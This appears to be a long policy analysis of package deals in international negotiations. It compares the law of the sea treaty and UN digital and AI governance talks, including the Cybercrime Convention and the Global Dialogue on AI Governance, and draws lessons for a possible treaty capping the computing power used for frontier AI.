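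Mining companies also had to promise to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy what it needed on the open market. Governments that joined had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. They were to share this cost roughly as they shared the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter.

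The amendment rule also worried American officials because it could have bound the United States to obligations that its Senate had never approved. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system. If it could not reach agreement within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind all parties once three-quarters had ratified them.

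### The American refusal

Ronald Reagan's administration reviewed the draft in 1981 and returned to the talks the next year with six objectives for the mining chapter. In a statement of 29 January 1982, Reagan promised to support ratification if the conference met these objectives (Reagan Library, 1982).

An interagency report attached to Bremer's *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (1982) listed eight minor changes to the seabed chapter, including a permanent seat on the Authority's council for as long as the United States remained the largest consumer of seabed minerals. The report blamed the Group of 77 for refusing to negotiate seriously, but acknowledged that many U.S. allies thought the treaty as a whole served them well even if its mining terms were poor. In *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*, Canada's negotiator, Beesley, called the conference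 "a smashing success".

On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no. The countries that abstained included Britain, West Germany, Italy and most of the Soviet bloc.

Reagan announced on 9 July that he would not sign the convention. His statement (Reagan Library, 1982) praised the navigation chapters but argued that the mining chapters would discourage mining, give the United States too little say, allow amendments without its approval, force private companies to hand over technology, and fail to assure future miners of access. He also objected that national liberation movements might share in the proceeds. Reagan pointed out that the countries that voted no or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output. That figure exaggerates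 the opposition because it includes the Soviet bloc, which his officials expected to sign early.

It is unclear whether better mining terms would have changed Reagan's mind. The Heritage Foundation's critique, *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years*, quotes his diary entry for 29 June 1982, which says he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". But the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from the same day record a discussion almost entirely about mining, and several officials still hoped to improve the text. The diary entry is only one line and conflicts with what Reagan had promised in January, but it is a reason not to assume that the mining chapter was the only obstacle.

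### Taking the navigation rights without joining

Reagan had rejected the treaty package, but in March 1983 he claimed the parts he liked. He announced that the United States would follow the treaty's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the ocean and would expect the same treatment in return. His statement also proclaimed an American 200-mile economic zone (Reagan Library, 1983).

Customary international law made this possible. When most states follow a rule over time and regard it as binding, the rule can become customary law, which applies even to countries that never signed a treaty. The interagency report had already argued that if the treaty took effect "even without us", its limits on coastal claims would still serve American interests.

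Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the end of the conference, objected that states could not pick the articles they liked from a package. Iran, which borders the Strait of Hormuz, declared when it signed that only parties would enjoy transit passage. UNCLOS Debate's *All important provisions of UNCLOS for freedom of navigation rights* sets out the opposite case, that all the important navigation rights are now customary law. It cites a 1984 ruling of the International Court of Justice, although that ruling was about the continental shelf and economic zones. In practice the American position has mostly held, partly because the US Navy regularly sails through waters where coastal states make excessive claims.

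Other states could have denied the United States navigation rights only by stopping its ships, which few were able to do. Excluding it would also have hurt them, because a rule of free passage is more useful when the largest navy observes it. Participation linkage is supposed to prevent this kind of free-riding, but it failed here because other states could not withhold the main benefit from a powerful state that rejected the accompanying obligations.

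Mining rights were easier to withhold. A company needs investors before it can mine, and investors want to know nobody else will claim the site. At the June 1982 meeting, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige expected most American seabed miners to move under a foreign flag if the treaty took effect with key countries in it. Richard Darman, a White House aide, thought the United States had "no practical choice of going it alone". Reagan's officials therefore tried to build a rival arrangement. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 83* made this a priority, along with persuading allies to reject the treaty's mining regime. In 1984 eight industrial countries agreed not to license overlapping sites, but most did not want a permanent alternative.

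### What the 1994 Agreement undid

The treaty needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and Guyana supplied the 60th in November 1993. Nearly all of them came from developing countries, and Iceland was the only Western industrial state to ratify. The treaty would enter into force a year later, with an expensive Authority and almost none of the countries that had the money or technology to use it.

Meanwhile, the mining boom had not arrived, though governments had spent years negotiating how to divide its profits. *Technology and International Negotiations*, published in 1982, the year of the vote, found that early forecasts had been far too optimistic. Many people had expected commercial mining by the mid-1970s, but the earliest plausible date was now the late 1980s. Mining companies had controlled most of the information, and even the delegations of rich countries knew little that the industry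 had not told them.

From 1990 to 1994, the UN Secretary-General held informal talks on Part XI, the mining chapter, and these produced a second treaty. Officially the treaty only "implements" Part XI, but its text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), rewrites much of that chapter.

The Agreement replaces the production limits with commercial principles and the rules of the world trade system. It also drops the compulsory sale of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries must obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority can still ask companies and their governments to help. Governments no longer have to finance the Enterprise. The Authority's staff carry out the Enterprise's functions until the Enterprise can start mining through joint ventures.

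Voting in the Authority's 36-member council also changed. Members are divided into groups such as large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining and major exporters, and a majority within any one group can now block a substantive decision. The state with the largest economy on the day the treaty took effect can claim a seat among the consumers. The text does not name that state, but it could only be the United States.

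The Agreement solved the amendment problem less completely. It removes the review conference and its special procedure, but the treaty's ordinary rules still allow an amendment on seabed mining to bind every party once three-quarters have ratified it. The council must first approve such an amendment by consensus, so a country with a council seat can block it, but a country without one may still be bound.

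The negotiators also made the Agreement's entry into force depend on which states joined. The original treaty could take effect with any 60 states, while the Agreement needed 40, including at least seven of the countries that had invested early in seabed mining, five of them developed. After the Agreement was adopted, any state that ratified the 1982 treaty automatically accepted the Agreement too, and no state could accept the Agreement without also accepting the treaty. States that had already ratified the treaty could sign under a simplified procedure and become bound after a year unless they objected.

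Under the revised terms, the seabed is still the common heritage of mankind, the Authority still licenses mining, and companies still hand over half of what they survey. A United Nations record shows that Mexico, the third country to ratify the original treaty, welcomed the revision in the General Assembly. Developing countries probably gave up less than the list of changes implies, because their economic zones were secure by then and profits from the seabed looked remote. But the order of events went against them. The naval powers had obtained navigation rights straight away, while the Group of 77 had accepted a promise of future mining benefits, which the industrial states could renegotiate before anyone had received them.

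### Who joined and who stayed out

The revision of the deep sea mining provisions brought in nearly all the industrial states. Germany and Australia joined in 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. Britain had declined to sign in December 1982 for reasons close to Reagan's. A minister told the House of Lords that the navigation terms were very desirable but that Britain could not sign "as the deep sea mining provisions stand" (Hansard, 1982).

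The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) entered into force in July 1996 and had 151 parties by the spring of 2024. The four countries that voted against the main treaty in 1982 all remain outside it, as do Colombia, Iran, Peru and several others.

The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent it and the Convention to the Senate that October. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate, and in 2012 opponents gathered 34 senators against it, enough to defeat it. The navy and presidents of both parties had supported joining. Opponents such as the Heritage Foundation argued that the country could enjoy the treaty's benefits without joining, because it already had its navigation rights under customary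 law and nobody had challenged its economic zone.

### Mining outside the treaty

The Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining thirty years after the Agreement. A clause in the Agreement lets a government set a two-year deadline, after which the council must consider a mining application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru used this clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and the deadline passed in 2023.

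The company then sought permission from the United States instead. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that allows US companies to mine the international seabed. Within days the company's American subsidiary applied to mine nodules in the Pacific. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which issues the permits, changed its rules so that companies can apply to explore and to mine in a single process.

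China and the head of the Authority objected that no state may unilaterally license mining on the international seabed. The United States replies, as Reagan did in 1983, that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that the treaty's mining rules do not bind a country that never joined. Parties to the treaty have promised not to recognise mining rights acquired outside it, so buyers and investors face some risk.

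A Canadian company that already held exploration contracts through the treaty moved outside it by going through the United States, the one large economy that had not joined. Officials in 1982 had worried about the reverse, that American companies would enter the treaty under foreign flags. The Authority has few means to stop this leakage. The American move also undermines the claim that the 1994 revision repaired the package, because the revision met most of Reagan's objections but did not make the United States accept that it needs international permission.

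### A second package for the high seas

The 1982 treaty contains little on protecting wildlife in waters beyond national control. In 2023 governments adopted a new agreement under it to fill that gap. This agreement was also a package: in 2011 a UN working group had recommended negotiating four subjects "together and as a whole". The European Union mainly wanted protected areas and environmental assessments. Developing countries wanted a share of the profits from marine genetic resources, the genetic material of sea creatures that companies can use in medicines and other products. The United States, Russia and Japan were among those that doubted whether a new treaty was necessary.

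| Subject | Who pressed for it | What the agreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Marine genetic resources | Developing countries, especially in Africa | Parties report what they collect and how they use it, and developed countries pay into a fund |
| Protected areas | The European Union and many island states | The parties can create them by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but a party can opt out on limited grounds |
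| Environmental assessments | The European Union and many island states | The country in charge of a harmful activity must assess it, but decides for itself whether to allow it |
| Capacity building and technology | Developing countries | Parties help with training, equipment and technology, on terms they agree between themselves |

The payment for genetic resources differs from the one in the seabed chapter. Developed countries initially pay an annual sum equal to half their contribution to the agreement's budget, whether or not anyone has made money from these resources, so the bargain does not depend on a forecast of an industry's profits.

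The agreement took effect on 17 January 2026, less than two and a half years after it opened for signature. The 1982 treaty, which also needed 60 ratifications, took almost twelve years. By January 2026 the new agreement had more than 80 parties, including Brazil, China, France and Japan. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified, and Russia has not signed.

This record supports the view that a package can attract members without driving away most rich states. But joining required little of governments, because the agreement's commitments are modest so far. Governments keep the final decision over their own activities and can opt out of some protected areas, and the agreement must not undermine existing bodies for fishing, shipping and seabed mining.

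### Did the package save the treaty or cost it the United States?

The case for the package begins with the 1960 conference, which dealt with only two subjects and failed. Coastal states had no reason to give the superpowers free passage through their straits without getting something in return, and they could interfere with ships if they were dissatisfied. A package gave them economic zones, and it gave countries with little coastline an interest in the seabed. Reagan's own officials thought it unrealistic to expect states to agree on any navigation rules other than those in the treaty.

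This argument is strong for the exchange of navigation rights for economic zones but weaker for the mining chapter. A majority of states wanted that chapter, but the treaty they got by insisting on it attracted almost no industrial members for twelve years. Today's near-universal treaty leaves out much of the chapter. The failure of 1960 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a single vote would have reversed the result.

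In 1982 the United States approved of nearly everything except the mining chapter and stayed out. Critics who blame the package for that are largely right, and Britain's behaviour supports them. It is harder to blame the package for the United States staying out after the 1994 Agreement, which removed most of what Reagan had objected to and led states with similar complaints to join. The Senate has also rejected single-subject treaties, such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. American opponents of the law of the sea still use arguments about the Authority, so the mining chapter has probably made ratification harder, but nobody can show that a narrower treaty would have passed.

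### What carries over to a compute treaty

The mining dispute resembles one that a cap on computing power could provoke. A few countries had the technology, and a majority wanted access to it and asked for compulsory transfers from private companies and an international enterprise to compete with them. Frontier developers would probably object to such terms as strongly as the mining companies did. The forecasting problem would recur because most of what governments know about the value of future AI systems comes from the companies building them.

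Leakage from a cap could take the same route as The Metals Company did, through a subsidiary in a country that stayed outside.

Other features of the law of the sea negotiations do not apply to AI. The naval powers needed the cooperation of dozens of states because those states bordered the straits. Far fewer governments have comparable leverage over frontier AI, so the case for making concessions to win nearly every state's consent is weaker for a compute cap than it was for the law of the sea.

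An American refusal would also do much more damage to an AI treaty than it did to the law of the sea. The law of the sea could survive it because the United States wanted to follow the navigation rules anyway, and because other states gained from those rules whether or not it signed. Custom is enough to govern how ships pass through a strait, but not to get inspectors into a data centre, and China would be unlikely to observe a cap alone.

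Delegates could also spend nine years negotiating the seabed rules and another twelve fixing them, because nobody was ready to mine. Companies are already training frontier AI systems, so a compute treaty that took as long would arrive after the systems it was meant to prevent had been built.

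## How United Nations digital negotiations joined development to security and technology

For more than twenty years, developing countries in United Nations digital negotiations have asked for money, technology and a share of control. They have had much less leverage than in the law of the sea talks, and have mostly received training, voluntary funds and forums for discussion.

### The information society summits

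The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. It was originally about spreading information technology to poorer countries, and governments added internet governance during the preparations. African states, led by Senegal, wanted a Digital Solidarity Fund to help pay for networks and equipment. Brazil, China and others wanted governments to share control over the internet's system of names and addresses. ICANN, a non-profit in California, ran that system under agreements with the US Department of Commerce.

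The Geneva meeting settled neither demand and sent each to its own expert group. In Tunis the United States kept its role, and the governments that had wanted to end it got the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that makes no binding decisions. The solidarity fund went ahead on voluntary contributions and raised little. The final document covers both subjects, but it is hard to find a trade between them because the rich countries gave up very little on either.

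The General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in December 2025. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments adopted the outcome by consensus. The outcome made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and kept a separate annual event, the WSIS Forum, as the main place where governments, companies and civil society work on the WSIS development programme.

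### A short list of crimes or a long one

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian project. Russia had helped prepare the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention, previously the main treaty on cybercrime, but never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* traces the Russian alternative to a July 2016 forum for security agencies in St Petersburg, held under the auspices of Russia's security service, the FSB. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to draft a new treaty.

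The United States and the members of the European Union voted no but still took part in the negotiations. Most other governments were going to write a treaty with or without them, so they had a reason to join and keep the treaty short. Nobody needed to add issues to win them over. This kind of participation is easy to miss in the bargaining models, where a reluctant state usually compares a deal with no deal.

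The main dispute was over which crimes to include. Western governments wanted a short list, mostly of offences that depend on computers, such as hacking, while Russia and its supporters wanted a long one that also covered political offences such as extremism. The two sides also disagreed about the treaty's name. ICC Sweden's *AHC 6th to 7th drafts compared* (2024), from the Swedish branch of the International Chamber of Commerce, shows two rival terms in brackets, "cybercrime" and "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes". The second could describe almost any offence committed with a phone. Russia later opposed the word "cybercrime", although Meduza points out that Russia's own 2016 draft had used it.

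Negotiators largely adopted the short list of offences. The final text, published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), has eleven articles that define offences. Seven cover hacking and related acts such as intercepting data, forgery and fraud. Three cover sexual offences, including child abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and one covers money laundering.

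Supporters of the long list got some recognition elsewhere in the Convention. The preamble mentions terrorism and trafficking in people, firearms, drugs and cultural property. Article 4 requires parties to make sure that crimes under other UN treaties they have joined also count as crimes when people commit them with computers, but it creates no new offences under the Convention.

### Evidence of crimes that are not on the list

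The Convention's police powers extend well beyond its eleven offences. At home, each party must be able to collect electronic evidence of any crime, subject to some limits. Parties must also help one another gather electronic evidence of these offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

A country that punishes criticism of its president with five years in prison can use the Convention to ask another government for a critic's emails, even though the Convention does not list that offence. The other government may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. A paragraph in Article 6 also rules out any reading of the Convention that permits the suppression of human rights. In the final session, Iran asked for a vote to delete that paragraph and lost by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. But these safeguards depend heavily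 on the government that receives the request, which has little reason to use them if it also jails its critics.

Rival camps wanted wide evidence sharing from the start. The Budapest Convention already let its parties cooperate on electronic evidence of any criminal offence, and Western police wanted such evidence too, because ordinary crimes now leave traces on phones and servers. The evidence rule did make up to some extent for Russia's loss of the long list of offences, since a government can obtain help with many of the offences that the negotiators left out. But the four-year threshold looks more like the bargain than the evidence rule does, because it kept minor offences out of the cross-border duties.

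### Training without a budget

Capacity building was in the negotiators' drafts well before the final round. ICC Sweden's comparison already lists it among the treaty's purposes, "in particular for the benefit of developing countries", with brackets only around the name of the crime in that clause. It is still one of three purposes in the final text.

The duties to provide this support are weak. Parties "shall consider" giving one another training and transferring technology on mutually agreed terms. They "shall endeavour" to make voluntary contributions to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which is to run an account for developing countries. Some duties to promote training are firmer, but no funding clause sets an amount or a deadline.

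Police training is linked to the treaty in Haas's substantive sense. A police force that does not know how to preserve data cannot answer a foreign request for it, so the training is closely tied to the treaty's subject and also benefits the countries that pay for it. A promise of subsidised computing power would fit less well in an AI treaty, because the recipients could use the chips for almost anything.

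Capacity building probably made the treaty more attractive. Digital Watch, which follows digital diplomacy from Geneva, reported that delegates praised the capacity-building provisions when the negotiating committee approved the text in August 2024. But developing countries had wanted this help from the start, and rich countries gave up little by agreeing to it. The drafts contain no sign that any group withheld its consent until it got these provisions.

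### The postponed list

The clearest bargain in the negotiation was an agreement to continue negotiating after the treaty was adopted. The committee recommended the treaty to the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024), which also directed the committee to start work on a supplementary protocol covering, among other things, "additional criminal offences as appropriate". The draft scheduled two ten-day sessions, the first two years after the treaty's adoption. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024 without a vote.

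The bargain gave supporters of the long list a date on which they could try again. Their opponents got a treaty without the list and a rule that at least 60 states must have joined the Convention before its members can consider a protocol for adoption. The Convention needs only 40 to take effect. If consensus fails, adopting a protocol requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting.

A state must join the Convention to join a protocol, but it can join the Convention alone. Governments that like the short list therefore do not have to accept the long one. Governments had no such choice about the seabed chapter in 1982.

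The first positions on the supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention appeared in mid-2026. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* covers the earliest, and *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) continues the account to November.

| Government | Position on the protocol |
|---|---|
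| Russia | Tabled a full draft that covers terrorism, extremism, arms and drug trafficking, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all for other harmful acts |
| China | Wants offences on terrorism, online gambling, intellectual property and the deliberate spread of false information with AI |
| Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador | Broadly support the talks but want limits or safeguards |
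| European Union, Norway, United Kingdom and New Zealand | Want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding offences |
| United States | Considers the talks premature because the Convention is not yet in force |

Russia's draft would also extend electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. In response to the proposals on AI, Anjum and Abdalla note that the Convention is technologically neutral, so fraud is already an offence whether or not it involves a chatbot.

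Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism when it first proposed it, but other governments removed that provision. If a protocol restores it, the reason will be that Russia kept asking, not that the treaty's sponsors had to widen it to win support. Fraud and scams are different because governments in Africa and Asia have their own reasons to want action on them. Russia may be able to support including those offences in exchange for support for its own.

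The committee's next formal session is due to run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the title of the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). The committee still has to agree on rules of procedure for the treaty's future conference, which it failed to do in January 2026. Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, describes a split over whether companies and civil society groups could attend. Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting, while the European Union and others wanted open access. The UN was so short of money that Vietnam paid for part of the interpretation.

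### Many signatures and three ratifications

The Convention had 72 signatories at its signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the number had reached 96 by 4 December 2026. They include China, Russia, Britain, Australia and two-thirds of the European Union's members. Canada signed in July 2026 and India, Indonesia and Norway in September, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States has not signed. It once played a leading role in the committee, but Tennant notes strong domestic opposition to the treaty, and American delegates stayed away from the January 2026 session.

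Signing commits a government to very little until it ratifies. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified, all with reservations. Qatar's reservations, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, reject all three articles on sexual offences. All three countries refused to let other parties take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Russia, which started the process, also plans to ratify with reservations. The law of the sea treaty, by contrast, allowed no reservations.

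The Convention shows that a treaty combining security and development can attract signatures from rival powers. It is much weaker evidence that the combination persuades states to accept burdensome obligations. The help for developing countries is voluntary, most signatories are not yet bound, and the governments that pushed hardest for a short treaty were already taking part in the negotiations for other reasons.

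### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on internet access, online safety, human rights, data and AI. World leaders adopted it in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future, a larger text that ranges from Security Council reform to development finance. When Russia tried to add a paragraph on non-interference at the last moment, the Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved to block it, and 143 governments agreed. Like the coastal states that opposed reservations in 1982, African governments did not want one unhappy state to reopen a package that contained provisions they had asked for.

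The Compact's provisions on AI funding became weaker during drafting. Early versions proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. The final text only asked the Secretary-General to suggest "innovative voluntary financing options", taking into account an expert group's recommendation for such a fund. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still appealing for contributions, with a target of $3 billion.

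Many developing countries in the Group of 77 wanted a share of the value that foreign companies make from their citizens' data, while the United States, Japan and the European Union cared more about keeping data moving across borders. The Compact gave both subjects to a new working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which is to discuss how to share the benefits of data and how to make cross-border flows safe. The two sides exchanged agenda items, each agreeing to discuss the other's subject without accepting an obligation on it.

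The most concrete result was governments' agreement to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which needed a further resolution.

### What the founding resolution set up

Spain and Costa Rica led almost a year of negotiations before the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. The resolution set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet.

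*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the resolution as a compromise. Developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to have a say over the panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI, which governments prefer to discuss in security forums.

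That exclusion makes the Dialogue an unlikely forum for the compute treaty. A cap would restrain the United States and China partly because each fears the other's military use of frontier AI, and the Dialogue cannot address that fear directly. It can still consider some security subjects, such as civilian AI systems that help people attack power grids or make pathogens.

The resolution also stated the Dialogue's purpose in terms of development, although safety is on the agenda. In the wording quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments are to discuss AI governance "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and closing digital divides.

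The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both helped to link AI to development. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. China followed in July with a resolution on capacity building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions passed by consensus. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same pairing of opportunity and risk across many international texts on AI. A government seeking a majority in the General Assembly had good reason to put development in its resolution's title.

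### Geneva, July 2026

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were the opportunities and wider effects of AI; the divide between countries that have the technology and those that do not; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights.

Attendance was high, but the counts vary. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes an event at which the co-chairs mentioned 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. All 193 UN members could attend, and on either count a large share did. Attending a two-day meeting costs a government little,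 but the expense matters to the poorest, and in April the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked for help with travel.

The six months of consultation before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, show more clearly what people wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the most. Safety therefore had wide support, mostly from groups that could not sign a treaty.

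The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked for a framework that shares AI's benefits and warned that countries risked depending on foreign systems trained on their own data. The European Union asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

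The co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condenses, found four areas where views were starting to converge:

- AI holds promise for development, provided governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
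- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, particularly the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes, but none of the four areas of convergence was devoted to it. Risk appears in the first area as something to weigh against opportunity. Nothing in the four areas would require a company to stop or change a training run, partly because the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions and co-chairs' summaries tend to keep what nobody objected to.

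The scientific panel warned of danger more directly. Its preliminary report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents lagged behind. It also found that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

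These figures help to explain the pattern of demands. Two countries hold about nine-tenths of that computing power, so most of the others have no frontier AI of their own to restrain, but they know from experience what it is like to lack access.

### The American refusal

American policy at the UN changed sharply after January 2025. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, 117 governments voted to appoint the scientific panel, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Kratsios repeated the position that month at a summit in New Delhi, saying his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

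The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva rather than a minister, which let it hear the discussion without endorsing it. Tanner and colleagues record that she spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty, although Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent.

China took the opposite position in the September debate. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for rules based on international consensus and criticised technological barriers, clearly referring to American controls on chip exports. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted the Dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure and skills. China's interest in cheap access is easily compatible with developing countries' interest in capacity, and China has pursued both in a separate organisation based in Shanghai.

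The breadth of the UN agenda may have made it easier for the United States to refuse. The administration's AI Action Plan says that international efforts promote "cultural agendas" as well as burdensome regulation. But the same officials would probably also have rejected a narrow UN body devoted to catastrophic risk. Kratsios dismissed both social equity and existential risk in the same speech, calling the latter an "ideological fixation." He objected to any international authority over AI, so dropping the development themes would have removed only one of his complaints.

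The Dialogue attracted well over a hundred governments, but it restricted none of them and did not win the full support of the government with the most computing power. It is therefore limited evidence of how bundling issues affects participation, and it does not show what a G77 government would demand in return for accepting an actual cap.

### Whether the Dialogue has drifted

Development has been part of the Dialogue's purpose from the beginning, and when members discuss access to computing power, they are doing what the General Assembly asked. Someone who wants an international body to prevent AI catastrophes could fairly say that the Geneva agenda puts development ahead of security, but this is not mission drift. The Dialogue has never had inspectors, and four existing UN offices share its secretariat.

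There is also little evidence that the UN's work on AI as a whole started with safety and drifted before 2025. The first General Assembly resolution on AI, in 2024, already tied safe systems to sustainable development, and the information society summits had set this pattern two decades earlier.

Since then, the UN's work has, if anything, moved slightly towards security. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held after the Geneva meeting, some participants thought the scientific panel had extended that work beyond capacity building to safety.

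Even without drift, a large UN forum with a broad agenda could draw ministers and experts, whose time is limited, away from a smaller negotiation on frontier AI. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The governments with the most to contribute to that negotiation have other places to meet, and the United States sends advisers to the Dialogue, so it has hardly been distracted.

The Dialogue's mandate may be tested in May 2027, when it meets in New York alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the last session currently authorized, so governments will have to decide whether to continue the Dialogue and for what purpose. If they made it mainly a body for verifying limits on frontier training, the development ministries that supported it in Geneva would have grounds to complain that it had drifted from its original purpose.

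## What AI talks outside the United Nations have bundled, and who joined

Any UN member can attend the Global Dialogue, but the sponsors of a summit or club choose whom to invite as well as what to discuss. Governments have negotiated about AI at a series of summits that began in Britain, in a new Chinese-led organisation, in direct talks between the United States and China, and in an American-led group on supply chains. None of these has limited the training of frontier AI.

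### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration concentrated on frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it also had short passages on bias, privacy and help for developing countries. Even the narrowest text in the summit series therefore covered several subjects, and later hosts gave the additional ones more attention. The United States and China both signed the declaration, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

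| Summit | Main subjects of the declaration | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, jobs, competition, energy use and trust | About 60 countries and organisations | United States and Britain |
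| New Delhi, February 2026 | Skills, access to computing power, science, growth, inclusion and trusted AI | 86 countries and two international organisations | No leading AI power |

Endorsements roughly tripled as the agenda widened, perhaps because hosts added subjects that new members wanted. But Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, and every government that came signed. The figure of 28 countries therefore reflects the guest list and is a poor measure of how many governments would have accepted a declaration on frontier risk.

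If bargaining explained the widening, some governments should have refused a narrow text and then joined once the host added their subject. China comes closest to this pattern, since it stayed out of the Seoul statement and signed in Paris, but it had already signed at Bletchley, where the text was narrowest. The developing countries at Bletchley did not hold out for a fund or a chapter on jobs, though the declaration was not binding, so they had little reason to.

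Paris also fits the bargaining explanation poorly because the United States and Britain, which had signed the narrower texts, did not sign the broader one. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It signed separate texts on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it is unlikely to have objected to the extra subjects themselves. It wanted the security content that had been central at Bletchley.

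A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covered at least as many subjects. The initiatives in that declaration are voluntary, and the American representative rejected global governance of AI that same week. The American government seems to have cared less about the number of subjects than about whether the wording implied regulation.

The hosts' priorities explain the additions better. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to safety. France wanted investment and an AI industry that served the public interest. In 2024, well before its guests negotiated the final text, it had already chosen themes such as the future of work. India presented itself as a voice for developing countries and organised its summit around access and growth. The names also changed with the host, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit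 in New Delhi.

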